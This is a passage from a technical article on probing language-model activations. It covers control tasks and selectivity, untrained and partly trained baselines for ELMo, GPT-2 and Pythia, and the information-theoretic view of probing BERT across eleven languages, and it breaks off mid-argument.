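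The MLP with one hidden layer was slightly better at the random task than at the real one, so its selectivity is negative. A reader could not tell this from its 92.3% on real heads alone.

Low selectivity has to be read differently for heads than for part-of-speech tags, though. A probe that applied one of the three rules to every word would get about a third of the control labels right on average, and to get the rest right, a probe has to memorize only which of the three rules applies to each word. Hewitt and Liang matched the frequencies of the real and control labels for part-of-speech tags, but for heads the two tasks have quite different answers, and a probe that always chose the last word would do badly on real heads. A selectivity of 6 points on heads therefore can't be compared with one of 26 points on tags.

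The choice of probe is also harder for this task, because the MLPs' advantage on real heads is no longer trivial. One hidden layer adds 3.3 points and two add 4.9. Hewitt and Liang think ELMo's activations probably contain some information about sentence structure that a bilinear probe cannot read. They accept that a researcher might therefore prefer an MLP, but advise restricting it carefully.

### Making probes more selective

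Hewitt and Liang tried five kinds of restriction, looking for settings that would reduce control accuracy while leaving real accuracy almost unchanged.

An MLP with 10 hidden units instead of 1,000 was much more selective on tags and nearly as accurate, and using 50 units had a similar effect on heads. With 10 units, the MLP has to compress each activation vector into ten numbers before it predicts a tag. This evidently leaves enough room for grammatical categories but makes it harder to keep thousands of arbitrary word–tag pairs apart. Limiting the rank of the linear probe's weight matrix, which also forces everything through a small set of intermediate numbers, gave similar results.

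Reducing the training data from 39,832 sentences to 4,000 or 400 raised selectivity on part-of-speech tags. Hewitt and Liang reasoned that a probe needs fewer examples to learn a general rule than to memorise a list. Part of the rise must also come from a lower ceiling on control accuracy, since 400 sentences contain far fewer distinct words and the probe can only guess the control labels of the rest. On dependency heads, the smaller training sets significantly reduced accuracy on the real task.

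Weight decay, which penalises large weights, could also produce accurate and selective probes, especially on heads. But it worked only at certain strengths, and a researcher would not know in advance which to choose.

Dropout, the most popular restriction at the time, was unreliable. It sets a random share of the numbers entering or leaving a layer to zero at each training step, so the probe can't depend too much on any one of them. Early stopping, which ends training after a fixed number of steps, hardly affected selectivity on tags, though it helped the MLPs on heads.

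The table gives each probe's accuracy on the real task, followed by its selectivity, for three versions: the default, one with 40% dropout, and one whose settings Hewitt and Liang chose by hand using the control tasks.

| Task and probe | Default | 40% dropout | Picked with control tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tags, linear | 97.2 / 26.0 | 97.1 / 29.8 | 97.0 / 33.0 |
| Tags, MLP, one hidden layer | 97.3 / 4.5 | 97.5 / 4.1 | 97.2 / 16.6 |
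| Tags, MLP, two hidden layers | 97.3 / 4.2 | 97.4 / 3.4 | 97.2 / 15.4 |
| Heads, bilinear | 89.0 / 6.6 | 90.4 / 16.7 | 91.0 / 7.9 |
| Heads, MLP, one hidden layer | 92.3 / −0.7 | 93.8 / 0.7 | 90.5 / 6.2 |
| Heads, MLP, two hidden layers | 93.9 / 1.9 | 94.7 / 1.3 | 92.8 / 3.0 |

On part-of-speech tagging, dropout made both MLPs slightly less selective. This is less surprising given that researchers use dropout to keep a model from doing much better on its training data than on new data. Memorising words doesn't cause such a gap, because the same words recur in the new sentences. Researchers who adjust dropout until the gap closes therefore have no reason to expect the memorising to stop.

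The chosen settings barely reduced tagging accuracy. The MLP with one hidden layer lost 0.1 points of accuracy on the real tags, while its selectivity rose from 4.5 to 16.6. (Hewitt and Liang give the size of its hidden layer as 10 units in one place and 45 in another.) They conclude that all of these probes, as usually configured, have far more capacity than necessary. Even after tuning, the linear and bilinear probes remained the most selective, and they required no long search for the right settings.

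Researchers who use selectivity still have to decide how much accuracy to give up for it. The bilinear probe with 40% dropout was more than twice as selective as the version Hewitt and Liang picked and only 0.6 points less accurate, so someone else might reasonably have picked it instead. Elena Voita and Ivan Titov later measured description lengths for the same tasks, which combine accuracy and the effort of reaching it in a single number.

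### The same control on newer models

ELMo is no longer a leading model, but researchers still build control tasks this way. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) applied the method to 25 models, from BERT to an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, and to texts in six languages. They trained probes to predict a word's inflection, such as plural or past tense, and its lexeme, the dictionary word it belongs to. "Walk" and "walked" therefore have the same lexeme label. For the control, they gave each word form a random label from the same set.

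The linear probes were again more selective on average, even though the MLPs had only 64 hidden units. For lexemes, the MLPs were more accurate but less selective, as Hewitt and Liang had found for tags. Selectivity for inflection was between 40 and 60 points across models and languages, but for lexemes it stayed close to zero at every depth, although linear probes on the early layers of the English models identified 80% to 100% of lexemes correctly.

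Li and Subramani infer that the high accuracy on lexemes comes mostly from surface correlations. But selectivity would probably be low on this task even for a network that represented lexemes very well. A word's form nearly always determines its lexeme ("walked" belongs to "walk" in every sentence), and it also determines the control label. A probe can therefore succeed at both tasks by memorising the label for each form. The real task is easier only when the probe can generalise from one form of a word to another, for instance by labelling "walked" correctly after training only on "walk". Selectivity works best for properties such as part of speech, which depend partly on context and extend to new words by rule.

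### Comparing ELMo's layers

A control score depends on both the activations and the probe, because the probe must identify each word from its activations to output the tag assigned to that word. If words are harder to identify from one layer's activations, control accuracy will be lower for that layer even with the same probe design. Hewitt and Liang used this dependence on activations to reconsider the claim that ELMo's first layer represents parts of speech better than its second.

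They also included an untrained network for comparison, a recurrent layer with random weights that runs on the word vectors the trained ELMo computes from spelling. It therefore starts with good information about individual words and mixes in information from neighbouring words without having learned how. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, had already found that probes on an untrained recurrent network can tag almost as well as probes on a trained one.

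The table has the results for part-of-speech tags, with control accuracies worked out from the other two figures.

| Activations | Linear: real | Linear: control | Linear: selectivity | MLP: real | MLP: control | MLP: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained recurrent network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 95.5 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 88.2 | 8.8 |

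With a linear probe, accuracy on real tags is 0.6 points higher for the first layer than for the second, close to the half-point difference that Peters and colleagues had reported. Selectivity is 5.4 points higher for the second layer. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's higher accuracy could come from word identity, which helps a probe a great deal in tagging, particularly in combination with other clues. The first layer is closer to the word vectors, so a probe can identify words there more easily. This alone could explain the 0.6-point difference, even if the first layer doesn't represent parts of speech any better.

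Li and Subramani's results give some support to one step of this argument. In the newer models, too, linear probes on lexemes became less accurate from the early layers to the later ones, so individual words seem to become harder to recognise with depth. It is still unclear whether ELMo's first layer has its advantage on tags because words are easier to recognise there. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, Hewitt writes that the results are consistent with this explanation but don't confirm it.

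The explanation is less convincing for heads. The bilinear probe attached 89.7% of words correctly on the first layer and 84.5% on the second, a much larger gap than for tags. (Hewitt and Liang's main results give 89.0% for the first layer.) Its selectivity was 6.7 on the first layer and 6.2 on the second. Hewitt and Liang write that all of their probes were more selective on the second layer, but their own figures for this probe show an exception. The first layer is ahead on both measures, so selectivity gives no reason to doubt that it is the better source of information about sentence structure for a bilinear probe.

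The comparison with an untrained network is a stronger reason to look at control accuracy. An MLP tagged 97.1% of words correctly from the untrained network's activations and 97.0% from ELMo's second layer, so accuracy alone does not show that the second layer had learned anything about parts of speech. But selectivity was higher on the second layer than on the untrained network, by 10.8 points with the linear probe and 7.2 points with the MLP. Hewitt and Liang reason that probes on the second layer have less access to word identity, so they must reach the same accuracy by using information about parts of speech that emerged when ELMo was trained.

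This is plausible, although the MLP still got 88.2% of control tags right on the second layer, so it could recognise most of the words in the text. Control tasks also test whether a probe can tell individual words apart, which tagging often doesn't require. A probe can label "quickly" and "slowly" as adverbs without distinguishing them, and ELMo already gets the "ly" from the spelling. If the second layer lost some of the difference between such words but kept what they have in common, control accuracy would fall while part-of-speech accuracy stayed high. Some of the second layer's success on tags might then come from the word vectors rather than from what the recurrent layers learned about context.

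For heads, accuracy alone shows the benefit of training. The bilinear probe found 79.9% of them in the untrained network, almost 10 points fewer than in ELMo's first layer. An MLP probe on the untrained network got 95.5% of the random attachments right but only 86.5% of the real ones. Its selectivity was therefore −9.0, the lowest that Hewitt and Liang report.

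## Probes on untrained and partly trained networks

Besides the control task, which replaces the labels, the other standard comparison is to train the same probe with the original labels on the activations of an untrained network. This network has the same design as the original, but its weights are left at their random starting values. It has learned nothing about language, so learning inside the network can't explain the probe's score. A researcher can also probe checkpoints, which are copies of a network saved at intervals during training, to see when the score begins to rise.

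Zhang and Bowman (2018) showed how strong this baseline can be when they compared how much grammar recurrent networks learn from different training objectives, such as language modelling and translation. Their untrained network came close to the trained ones at part-of-speech tagging when the probe had plenty of labelled examples, but fell well behind when they cut the probe's training set. They also trained probes to identify neighbouring words, and the untrained network did better than the trained ones at this task. The trained networks' success at tagging therefore can't be explained simply by their keeping better track of nearby words.

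### Why random weights keep words apart

A language model first looks up a vector for each word. Before training, these vectors are random, and random vectors with many entries are nearly always close to perpendicular. The cosine of the angle between two of them (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle) is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size for vectors with $d$ entries, or 0.03 when $d$ is 1,000. The layers then multiply the vectors by random matrices, which at the usual starting scale tend to keep distant vectors far apart. In a transformer, each layer also adds its result to the vector it received, so the word's original vector remains part of the sum.

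The layers also mix in the surrounding words, but those change from sentence to sentence while the word's own contribution stays much the same. A probe trained on many examples of a word can therefore learn to pick out that contribution. Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem guarantees only that different texts produce some difference in the activations, but here the differences between words are large enough for a simple probe to find.

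Random vectors don't group similar words, however. In an untrained network, "dog" is about as far from "cat" as it is from "quickly". Training moves words with similar uses closer together, so a probe that has seen a few labelled nouns can recognise others. This explains why Zhang and Bowman's result depended on the size of the probe's training set. On an untrained network, the probe has to learn the tags largely word by word, as in a control task, and the ceiling for control accuracy becomes a rough guide to its accuracy on real tags. If the smaller training set covers 75% of the held-out tokens instead of 96%, and guesses are right one time in ten, the ceiling drops from 96.4% to 77.5%. (Clues from neighbouring words can raise the real score somewhat, and words with several possible tags lower it.)

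### Random tags on an untrained GPT-2

Control tasks and untrained networks can lead to opposite conclusions about the same probing method. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) found this in *Probing via Prompting* using GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. They used the small version, which has 12 layers and 117 million weights, and a copy with all its weights reset at random.

Li and colleagues were testing an alternative to probes. The researcher gives the model a sentence followed by one word from it, and takes the model's next prediction as that word's tag. To make this work, they trained a prefix while keeping the model's own weights fixed. The prefix is a series of 200 vectors that correspond to no real words and are placed before the sentence. They compared this method with a linear probe and an MLP probe. The scores in the table are percentages for part-of-speech tags, and the last row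 is for always guessing the most common tag.

| Method | Network | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Trained | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 |
| MLP probe | Trained | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 |
| Prompting | Trained | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 |
| Linear probe | Untrained | 38.84 | 35.76 | 3.08 |
| MLP probe | Untrained | 47.89 | 45.71 | 2.18 |
| Prompting | Untrained | 13.14 | 7.66 | 5.48 |
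| Most common tag | None | 12.58 | 6.58 | 6.00 |

On the real tags, prompting did best on the trained network. On the untrained one, it barely beat guessing, while the MLP got almost half the tags right. This suggests that prompting learns very little by itself. Other tasks showed the same pattern. In semantic role labelling, which identifies who did what to whom, prompting scored 85% on the trained network and the MLP scored 84%. On the untrained network, the MLP still scored 53%, but prompting scored 33%, exactly the same as always choosing the most common role.

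The control task on the trained network led to the opposite conclusion. Prompting learned the random tags better than either probe and had the lowest selectivity of the three.

Li and colleagues traced the contradiction to the assumption that only the probe can learn a control task, since no network was trained on the random labels. They found that control accuracy depends on the activations as well as on the probe. When they ran the control task on the untrained GPT-2, accuracy fell by 13 points for the linear probe, 24 for the MLP and 67 for prompting. If only the probe mattered, accuracy would not have changed with the network.

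Always guessing the most common tag gives a selectivity of 6 points, because the most common real tag covers more of the text than the most common control tag. All three methods score below that on the untrained network, so prompting's selectivity of 5.48 is no evidence that it found any grammar there.

### What selectivity still measures

The assumption is partly right, because no network contains the list of random tags. But a probe can apply the list only if it can recognise each word from the activations, as Hewitt and Liang noted when they compared ELMo's layers.

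Low selectivity is still a reason to doubt a high score on real tags, whether the low selectivity comes from the probe's capacity or from activations that make words easy to recognise. Selectivity is also a reasonable way to choose between probes that read the same activations. The GPT-2 probes don't quite meet that condition, because the linear probe read only the last layer while the MLP read a mixture of all twelve.

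Comparing selectivity across networks is riskier, because a change may come from how easily the probe can recognise the words. In GPT-2, control accuracy was higher on the trained network, but Hewitt and Liang found it lower on ELMo's trained layers than on their untrained one. Their untrained network kept ELMo's trained word vectors and randomised only the layer above them, whereas Li and colleagues randomised all the weights. This may explain much of the difference in results, and a score for "an untrained network" is hard to interpret without knowing which weights were random.

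Untrained networks can also be misleading about a method's capacity, because a method that fails on random weights may still be able to memorise. Prompting scored only 13% on the untrained GPT-2, but on the trained model it learned random tags for almost three quarters of the text. A prefix influences the output only through the network's own layers, and Li and colleagues suggest that a prefix can steer a trained model, while the noise in a random one interferes. They also accept that the prefix has its own weights and could learn part of the task.

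### Selectivity during training

The research group EleutherAI published checkpoints from the whole of training for its Pythia language models, which makes them well suited to studying how these scores develop. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on every layer of two Pythia models, with 410 million and 1 billion weights, at 19 checkpoints from step 1 to step 143,000. They used 12 tasks, each with a control task.

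Real scores usually rose during training, while control scores changed little by comparison. For many tasks, such as part of speech, the selectivity curve therefore had almost the same shape as the curve of real scores but was lower. This differs from the large drop in GPT-2. Li and colleagues trained their probes for one pass through the data, and Wang and colleagues for ten. Slow learning on random activations might therefore explain part of the contrast, but nobody has tested this across the two set-ups.

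Two tasks, dependency length and dependency depth, had negative selectivity at every checkpoint in both models. Length is the direction and approximate distance from a word to its head, sorted into nine classes. Depth is the number of steps from a word to the root of the sentence, sorted into twelve. Both labels depend heavily on the sentence. In "the dog barked", the head of "dog" is the next word, but in "the dog that chased the cat barked", it is five words away. A probe that has memorised one length label for "dog" can't get both right, whereas the control label for "dog" is always the same.

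A formula makes the difference clear. If a probe knows only the type of each word, its best possible accuracy is

$$\sum_v p(v)\,\max_y p(y\mid v)$$

where $p(v)$ is the share of tokens that belong to type $v$, and $p(y\mid v)$ is how often that type has the label $y$. In a control task every type has a single label, so the sum is 1, apart from types the probe never met in training. For dependency length it is much lower. The probe can make up the difference only by reading information about context, and selectivity stays negative unless this information brings real accuracy above control accuracy. A negative score is therefore compatible with activations that contain a good deal of grammar. Indeed, selectivity on both tasks rose steadily during training.

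The opposite happened in five tasks that ask for a statistic about words instead of a class. One is the logarithm of a word's overall frequency, and the others concern how likely a word is after the previous one or two. Wang and colleagues scored these probes with $R^2$:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}$$

Here $y_i$ is the correct value, $\hat{y}_i$ is the probe's prediction and $\bar{y}$ is the average of the correct values. A perfect probe scores 1, a probe that always predicts the average scores 0, and a probe with larger errors than that scores below 0.

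In these tasks, no word or sequence of words in the test set appeared as an item in the training set. The control probe memorises a random value for each training item, but those values say nothing about the new ones. Its predictions still vary, because it applies the weights it learned to new activations. If the predictions have variance $s^2$ and are unrelated to correct values with variance $\sigma^2$ and the same average, the expected squared error is $\sigma^2 + s^2$, and

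$$R^2 \approx 1 - \frac{\sigma^2+s^2}{\sigma^2} = -\frac{s^2}{\sigma^2}$$

Subtracting a negative control score makes selectivity higher than the real score. For some of these tasks, selectivity exceeded 1. On word frequency, the best real score at the end of training was 0.89 in both models, so a control score below −0.11 would be enough to raise selectivity above 1.

Subtracting the control score then rewards memorisation, which Hewitt and Liang meant it to penalise. A control probe that fits its random values more closely makes more varied predictions on new items, so its score falls and selectivity rises. Since the test items are new, a probe can't get its score on the real task by memorising whole items, and a researcher loses little by reporting that score alone.

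Neither case much affected Wang and colleagues' main analysis, which tested whether the training signal acts most strongly along the directions a probe uses before selectivity rises fastest. When they replaced selectivity with the real score, the order of these two events changed for only 2 of the 24 combinations of task and model. They still advise caution about timing on tasks with negative selectivity.

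Control tasks helped more with calibrating the measure itself. When they trained part-of-speech probes on 1/64 of the data, the peak of the training-signal measure rose to about three times its full-data height, taking the median of the three layers they examined. After they subtracted the control probe's value of the same measure, the peak was only 6% higher than with the full data, since the smaller training set affected both probes in a similar way.

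### Success before the first training step

Researchers can also use checkpoints to test whether a network contains information before its output reflects it. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared probes with the models' own predictions throughout Pythia's training. One of the tasks was indirect-object identification. After "Lisa and Jane went to the store. Jane waited. Lisa gave the ring to", the model should prefer "Jane" to "Lisa". A linear probe had to predict whether the recipient was the first or second name in the prompt.

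On the largest model, with 6.9 billion weights, the probe scored 0.928 before training began, while the model's own answers became accurate only later. Without the score at initialisation, the network would seem to have learned the answer before it could output it. He and colleagues conclude that learning can't fully explain the early gap between the probe's accuracy and the model's.

The prompts came in pairs with the same words in a different order, so counting words would not reveal the answer. The untrained network must therefore preserve information about word order as well as which words appear. It can do this with random weights because a transformer's design lets the position of each word affect how it combines with the others. Shuffling the labels would not have exposed the problem. Probes trained on shuffled labels stayed below 0.56, which shows that the probe needed a real pattern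 but not that the network had to learn it.

The table has results for four tasks on the same model. They come from a slightly different linear probe, which gives 0.92 instead of 0.928 for the indirect object.

| Task | Probe, before training | Probe, after training | Model's own answers, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb agrees with subject, simple sentences | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Verb agrees with subject, after "that admires the senators" and similar clauses | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
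| Indirect object | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Greater of two numbers | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.63 |

The evidence for early knowledge is much stronger for simple agreement, where the model is given a prompt such as "The keys to the cabinet" and has to choose between "are" and "is". The probe started at 0.60 and was nearly perfect by step 512, when the model's own answers were still at chance. Most of that rise happened during training, so the network had apparently acquired the information before its output layer could use it.

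The number task is harder to interpret. On the trained model, the probe was always right about which of two numbers was greater, while the model's own answers were right only 63% of the time. But a probe on random weights was right 86% of the time, and it could have learned the sizes of the numbers from its labels, so the gap doesn't establish that the trained model works out the answer and fails to give it. The prompts used the numbers from 2 to 99, and each appeared in about 40 of the 2,000 prompts. If the activations show which number came first and which second, a linear probe can learn that 95 is usually the greater number and 4 the smaller. He and colleagues kept both orders of a pair in the same fold, but individual numbers could appear in both training and test prompts, so the probe could reuse what it had learned about them.

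### Choosing the alternative to rule out

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes a general argument from failures of this kind. Its title refers to a neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. A standard analysis at the time found brain areas that seemed to respond. The paper points to similar results for networks with random weights. Plausible explanations of such networks have come from probes, feature attribution (which scores how much each part of an input contributed to an output), sparse autoencoders (which break activations into many simpler components) and even causal analyses.

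Its remedy is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers should state which other computations could have produced the same observations, test their finding against those alternatives, and report the remaining uncertainty.

Training clearly taught Pythia something, so comparing it with a random network often doesn't test the most plausible alternative explanation for a probe's accuracy. The question is usually whether the probe has found the property it is named after or a simpler one that correlates with it. A baseline designed to test for the simpler property can be more informative than random weights or random labels.

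Wang and colleagues used such a baseline for verb agreement. Their probe had to predict from the words before a verb whether it would be singular or plural, in sentences with one to four nouns of the opposite number between the subject and the verb. Always choosing the more common answer was 66.9% accurate. A rule that used no network, and predicted whichever answer had most often followed the last word before the verb in the training sentences, was 84.7% accurate. This may be because the last word is often one of the intervening nouns, so a singular noun there suggests a plural verb. The probe reached about 93% after roughly 1,000 training steps, so the fair measure of what the activations added is the gain of about 8 points over this rule, not the 26 points over the most common answer.

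Their word statistics allow a similar test, because the likelihood of a word after the previous one splits into two parts:

$$\log p(x_t\mid x_{t-1}) = \log p(x_t) + \mathrm{PMI}(x_t;x_{t-1})$$

The first part is the word's overall frequency. The second, pointwise mutual information, is how much the previous word raises or lowers its chances. A probe could do well on the left side just by recognising common words, so Wang and colleagues also trained probes on the second part alone. At the end of training, the best $R^2$ in the model with 1 billion weights was 0.82 for the left side and 0.63 for the second part. The corresponding test for the likelihood of a word after the previous two isolates what the earlier of the two adds. The score was 0.76 for the full likelihood and 0.18 for the isolated part.

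## Grammar in BERT across eleven languages: probing as an estimate of mutual information

Hewitt and Liang advised researchers to choose probes that are bad at memorising. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, instead recommended the most accurate probe available, however large. They argued that probing aims to estimate the mutual information between a network's activations and a property, and that a better probe gives a better estimate.

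They applied this to BERT in eleven languages, from English and Czech to Tamil and Basque, and compared its activations with word vectors that don't depend on context. They also proved that, under a mild assumption, BERT's activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence they were computed from. This was awkward for their own approach, because it means nobody needs a probe to find out whether BERT has added or lost any of that information.

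### Why a better probe gives a better estimate

Let $q(y\mid x)$ be the probability that a probe gives to the correct label $y$ after reading the activations $x$. The probe's cross-entropy, $H_q(Y\mid X)$, is the average of $-\log_2 q(y\mid x)$. The conditional entropy $H(Y\mid X)$ has the same form, but it uses the true probability $p(y\mid x)$, which nobody knows. Multiplying and dividing by $q$ inside the logarithm splits it into two parts:

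$$H(Y\mid X) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 p(y\mid x)\big] = \underbrace{-\mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 q(y\mid x)\big]}_{H_q(Y\mid X)} \; - \; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{p(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}\right]}_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all text. The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the probe's error and is never negative. Since mutual information is $H(Y) - H(Y\mid X)$, it follows that

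$$I(Y;X) = H(Y) - H_q(Y\mid X) + \mathrm{KL} \;\ge\; H(Y) - H_q(Y\mid X)$$

In English, the entropy of a word's part-of-speech tag was 3.61 bits, and the best probe on BERT left 0.23 bits of uncertainty. BERT's activations therefore carry at least 3.38 bits of information about the tag. If a smaller probe had left 0.40 bits, the bound would have been 3.21 bits. Both bounds would be correct, but 3.38 is closer to the true mutual information. Adding weights to a probe cannot push the bound above the true value, so on this view there is no reason to restrict the probe's size.

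Hewitt and Liang asked whether a high score means that the activations encode grammar or that the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues call this a false dichotomy. Suppose a probe memorises that "the" is a determiner. It can use this fact on new sentences only if it can identify the word from the activations, and any activations that identify the word also carry information about its tag.

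The bound holds for averages over all text, but a researcher can only average over a test set. The Marathi test set had 412 words. If the probe's losses on individual words had a standard deviation of 2 bits, their average would have a standard error of about 0.1 bits. An unusually easy test set could therefore push the estimate above the true mutual information.

### As much grammar as the sentence itself

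BERT computes a vector for each word from the whole sentence, reading in both directions. Let $S$ be the sentence and $X = f(S)$ the vectors that BERT computes from it. By the data processing inequality, this step cannot add information about a label:

$$I(Y;f(S)) \le I(Y;S)$$

Now suppose that no two inputs give the same vectors. Then some function $f^{-1}$ turns the vectors back into the sentence, and the inequality applies to this function too. The two steps together give

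$$I(Y;S) \;\ge\; I(Y;X) \;\ge\; I\big(Y;f^{-1}(X)\big) = I(Y;S)$$

The first and last quantities are equal, so the middle one must equal them too. The argument also works for the vector of a single word, provided that each vector belongs to only one position in one sentence. Pimentel and colleagues titled this part of their paper "You Know Nothing, BERT", but the proof would also work for ELMo or a network with random weights.

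The argument depends on the assumption that no two inputs share a vector. To Pimentel and colleagues, a shared vector seemed infinitely unlikely because sentences are countable, like the whole numbers, whereas the possible vectors form a continuum. This shows that every sentence could have its own vector, but not that BERT does give each sentence its own. The same reasoning would apply to a network that gave every sentence the same vector.

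Nikolaou and colleagues proved in 2025 that, in one family of models, different texts almost surely get different final vectors. Because the network consists of smooth operations, the squared distance between two texts' vectors is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set so small that random weights have no chance of falling in it. The proof rules out the first possibility by constructing weights that separate the two texts. It then shows that gradient descent, the usual training procedure, cannot move the weights into that set. An engineer could still deliberately make two texts share a final vector, for instance by giving two words identical starting vectors.

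The theorem covers decoder-only transformers, such as GPT-2 and Llama, in which each vector depends only on the text up to its position, so it does not cover BERT. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result, but only for untrained transformers. Uniqueness is therefore still an assumption for a trained BERT, though a very plausible one.

The conclusion also changes slightly for decoder-only models. Each word's vector determines only the text up to and including that word, so only the last word's vector determines the entire text. If a sentence begins with "Run", BERT's vector for that word can encode whether it is a verb or a noun, but a decoder's cannot.

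### What it means for the information to be there

For a label that depends on the text, "the information is there" means that some function of the activations, however complicated, could predict the label as well as anyone could from the text. In this sense, the information is also there for the label "the number of letters in this sentence is prime". This doesn't imply that the network has computed the label, that a probe of reasonable size could learn it, or that later layers use it.

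The differences that carry the information can also be tiny. When Nikolaou and colleagues compared 100,000 texts, the two closest vectors in the first layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model were 0.001 apart. A difference that small contributes as much to mutual information as a large one, as long as the vectors remain distinct.

Attempts to recover text from activations show how much computation it can take to use this information. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, a 2026 study of GPT-2, reconstructs a text one token at a time. The method puts an arbitrary vector in place of the unknown token, adjusts the vector until the network produces nearly the right activations, and then tests the real tokens closest to it. With up to 1,000 adjustments and 2,000 candidates per token, it recovered 66.9% of ten-token texts exactly. With up to 2,000 adjustments and 10,000 candidates, it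 recovered 97.5%, taking 27.5 seconds per token. The remaining errors were mostly common function words, whose vectors have many close neighbours.

The activations held the same information in both settings, and only the effort spent reading them differed. SIPIT, which tests real tokens throughout the search, recovered every text in the same study's comparison and took 0.65 seconds per token. Both methods also run the network to check their guesses, which an ordinary probe cannot do.

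### Infinite information in networks with continuous inputs

Researchers had a related problem measuring how much information each layer keeps about the network's input. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) reported that this information rises and then falls during training, and proposed that the fall explains why networks do well on new examples. Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* that its true value is generally infinite for continuous inputs unless the network adds noise.

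For example, if a number between 0 and 1 is equally likely to take any value, each of its infinitely many binary digits carries 1 bit of information. A layer that transforms the number reversibly and without noise preserves all of this information, so the mutual information between the number and the activation is infinite, whatever the weights are.

With a finite set of inputs, the mutual information between the input and a layer is finite but just as unhelpful. In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) explain that it equals the entropy of the input for almost every choice of weights if the layers use strictly increasing functions. One such function is tanh, which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. One network in this debate had 4,096 equally likely inputs, so each layer carried 12 bits about the input before, during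 and after training. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) extends the result to leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of replacing them with zero.

The rise and fall came from the measuring method. To get finite, changing values, researchers had sorted each activation into one of a fixed number of bins and treated all the values in a bin as equal. These bins are not part of the network, and choosing different ones changes the estimate. Saxe and colleagues showed that as the weight of a single tanh neuron grows, nearly all of its activations move towards −1 or 1 and land in the two outermost bins, so the estimate falls to about 1 bit. With ReLU, the estimate keeps rising.

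Goldfeld and colleagues found that the binned estimates do track clustering, meaning how closely the activations of inputs from the same class gather together. Clustering depends on the distances between activations, but mutual information does not, because it stays the same under any reversible re-encoding. Amjad and Geiger (2018), in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, argue that a training objective based on mutual information cannot capture properties of the activations a network learns, partly because of this invariance.

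A layer's information about a label can't exceed the label's entropy, which is 3.61 bits for English parts of speech. Every layer that preserves the input contains the same amount of this information, both before and after training. If a probe's score changes from one such layer to the next, the cause must be the probe's error, apart from sampling noise.

### What context adds in eleven languages

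Pimentel and colleagues agreed with Hewitt and Liang that a probe's score needs a baseline. They proposed a control function, which simplifies the activations and keeps the real labels, whereas Hewitt and Liang's control tasks replace the labels. The one they used maps BERT's vector for a word in a sentence to a fixed vector for that word, which removes the context. In practice, researchers don't have to invert BERT to do this, because they know the word and can look up its vector.

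The gain is the information that the simplification removes. For a control function $c$,

$$\mathcal{G} = I(Y;X) - I(Y;c(X)) = H(Y\mid c(X)) - H(Y\mid X)$$

The data processing inequality guarantees that the gain is never negative. Since neither entropy on the right is known, Pimentel and colleagues estimated each with the cross-entropy of a separate MLP probe. For each estimate, they trained 50 probes of varying depth and size, chose the one that did best on validation data, and measured its cross-entropy on test data.

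Most of the comparisons used fastText, which gives each word a single vector built partly from pieces of its spelling. In English, the probe on fastText vectors left 0.39 bits of uncertainty about the tag, compared with 0.23 for BERT. BERT's estimated gain over fastText was therefore 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the original 3.61 bits of uncertainty.

They used one multilingual BERT model for all the languages but separate fastText vectors for each. The table gives their results in bits, with gains also shown as a percentage of the label's entropy. The last column is for dependency labels, which name a word's relation to its head, such as subject or object.

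| Language | Entropy of tag | Left after BERT | Left after fastText | Estimated gain, tags | Estimated gain, dependency labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 3.17 | 0.36 | 0.29 | −0.06 (−2.0%) | 0.13 (3.1%) |
| Czech | 3.33 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.02 (0.5%) | 0.17 (4.1%) |
| English | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.16 (4.4%) | 0.55 (12.2%) |
| Finnish | 3.17 | 0.25 | 0.19 | −0.06 (−2.0%) | 0.10 (2.2%) |
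| Indonesian | 3.24 | 0.38 | 0.35 | −0.03 (−0.8%) | 0.36 (8.6%) |
| Korean | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.27 (8.8%) | 0.36 (8.7%) |
| Marathi | 3.17 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.14 (4.4%) | 0.26 (6.5%) |
| Tamil | 3.15 | 0.58 | 0.47 | −0.11 (−3.5%) | 0.06 (1.6%) |
| Telugu | 2.73 | 0.42 | 0.42 | −0.00 (−0.1%) | 0.23 (6.2%) |
| Turkish | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | −0.13 (−4.2%) | 0.05 (1.2%) |
| Urdu | 3.23 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.09 (2.8%) | 0.30 (8.0%) |

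For part-of-speech tags, the estimated gain was positive in only five of the eleven languages. The negative figures don't contradict the theorem, because each cross-entropy includes its own probe's error:

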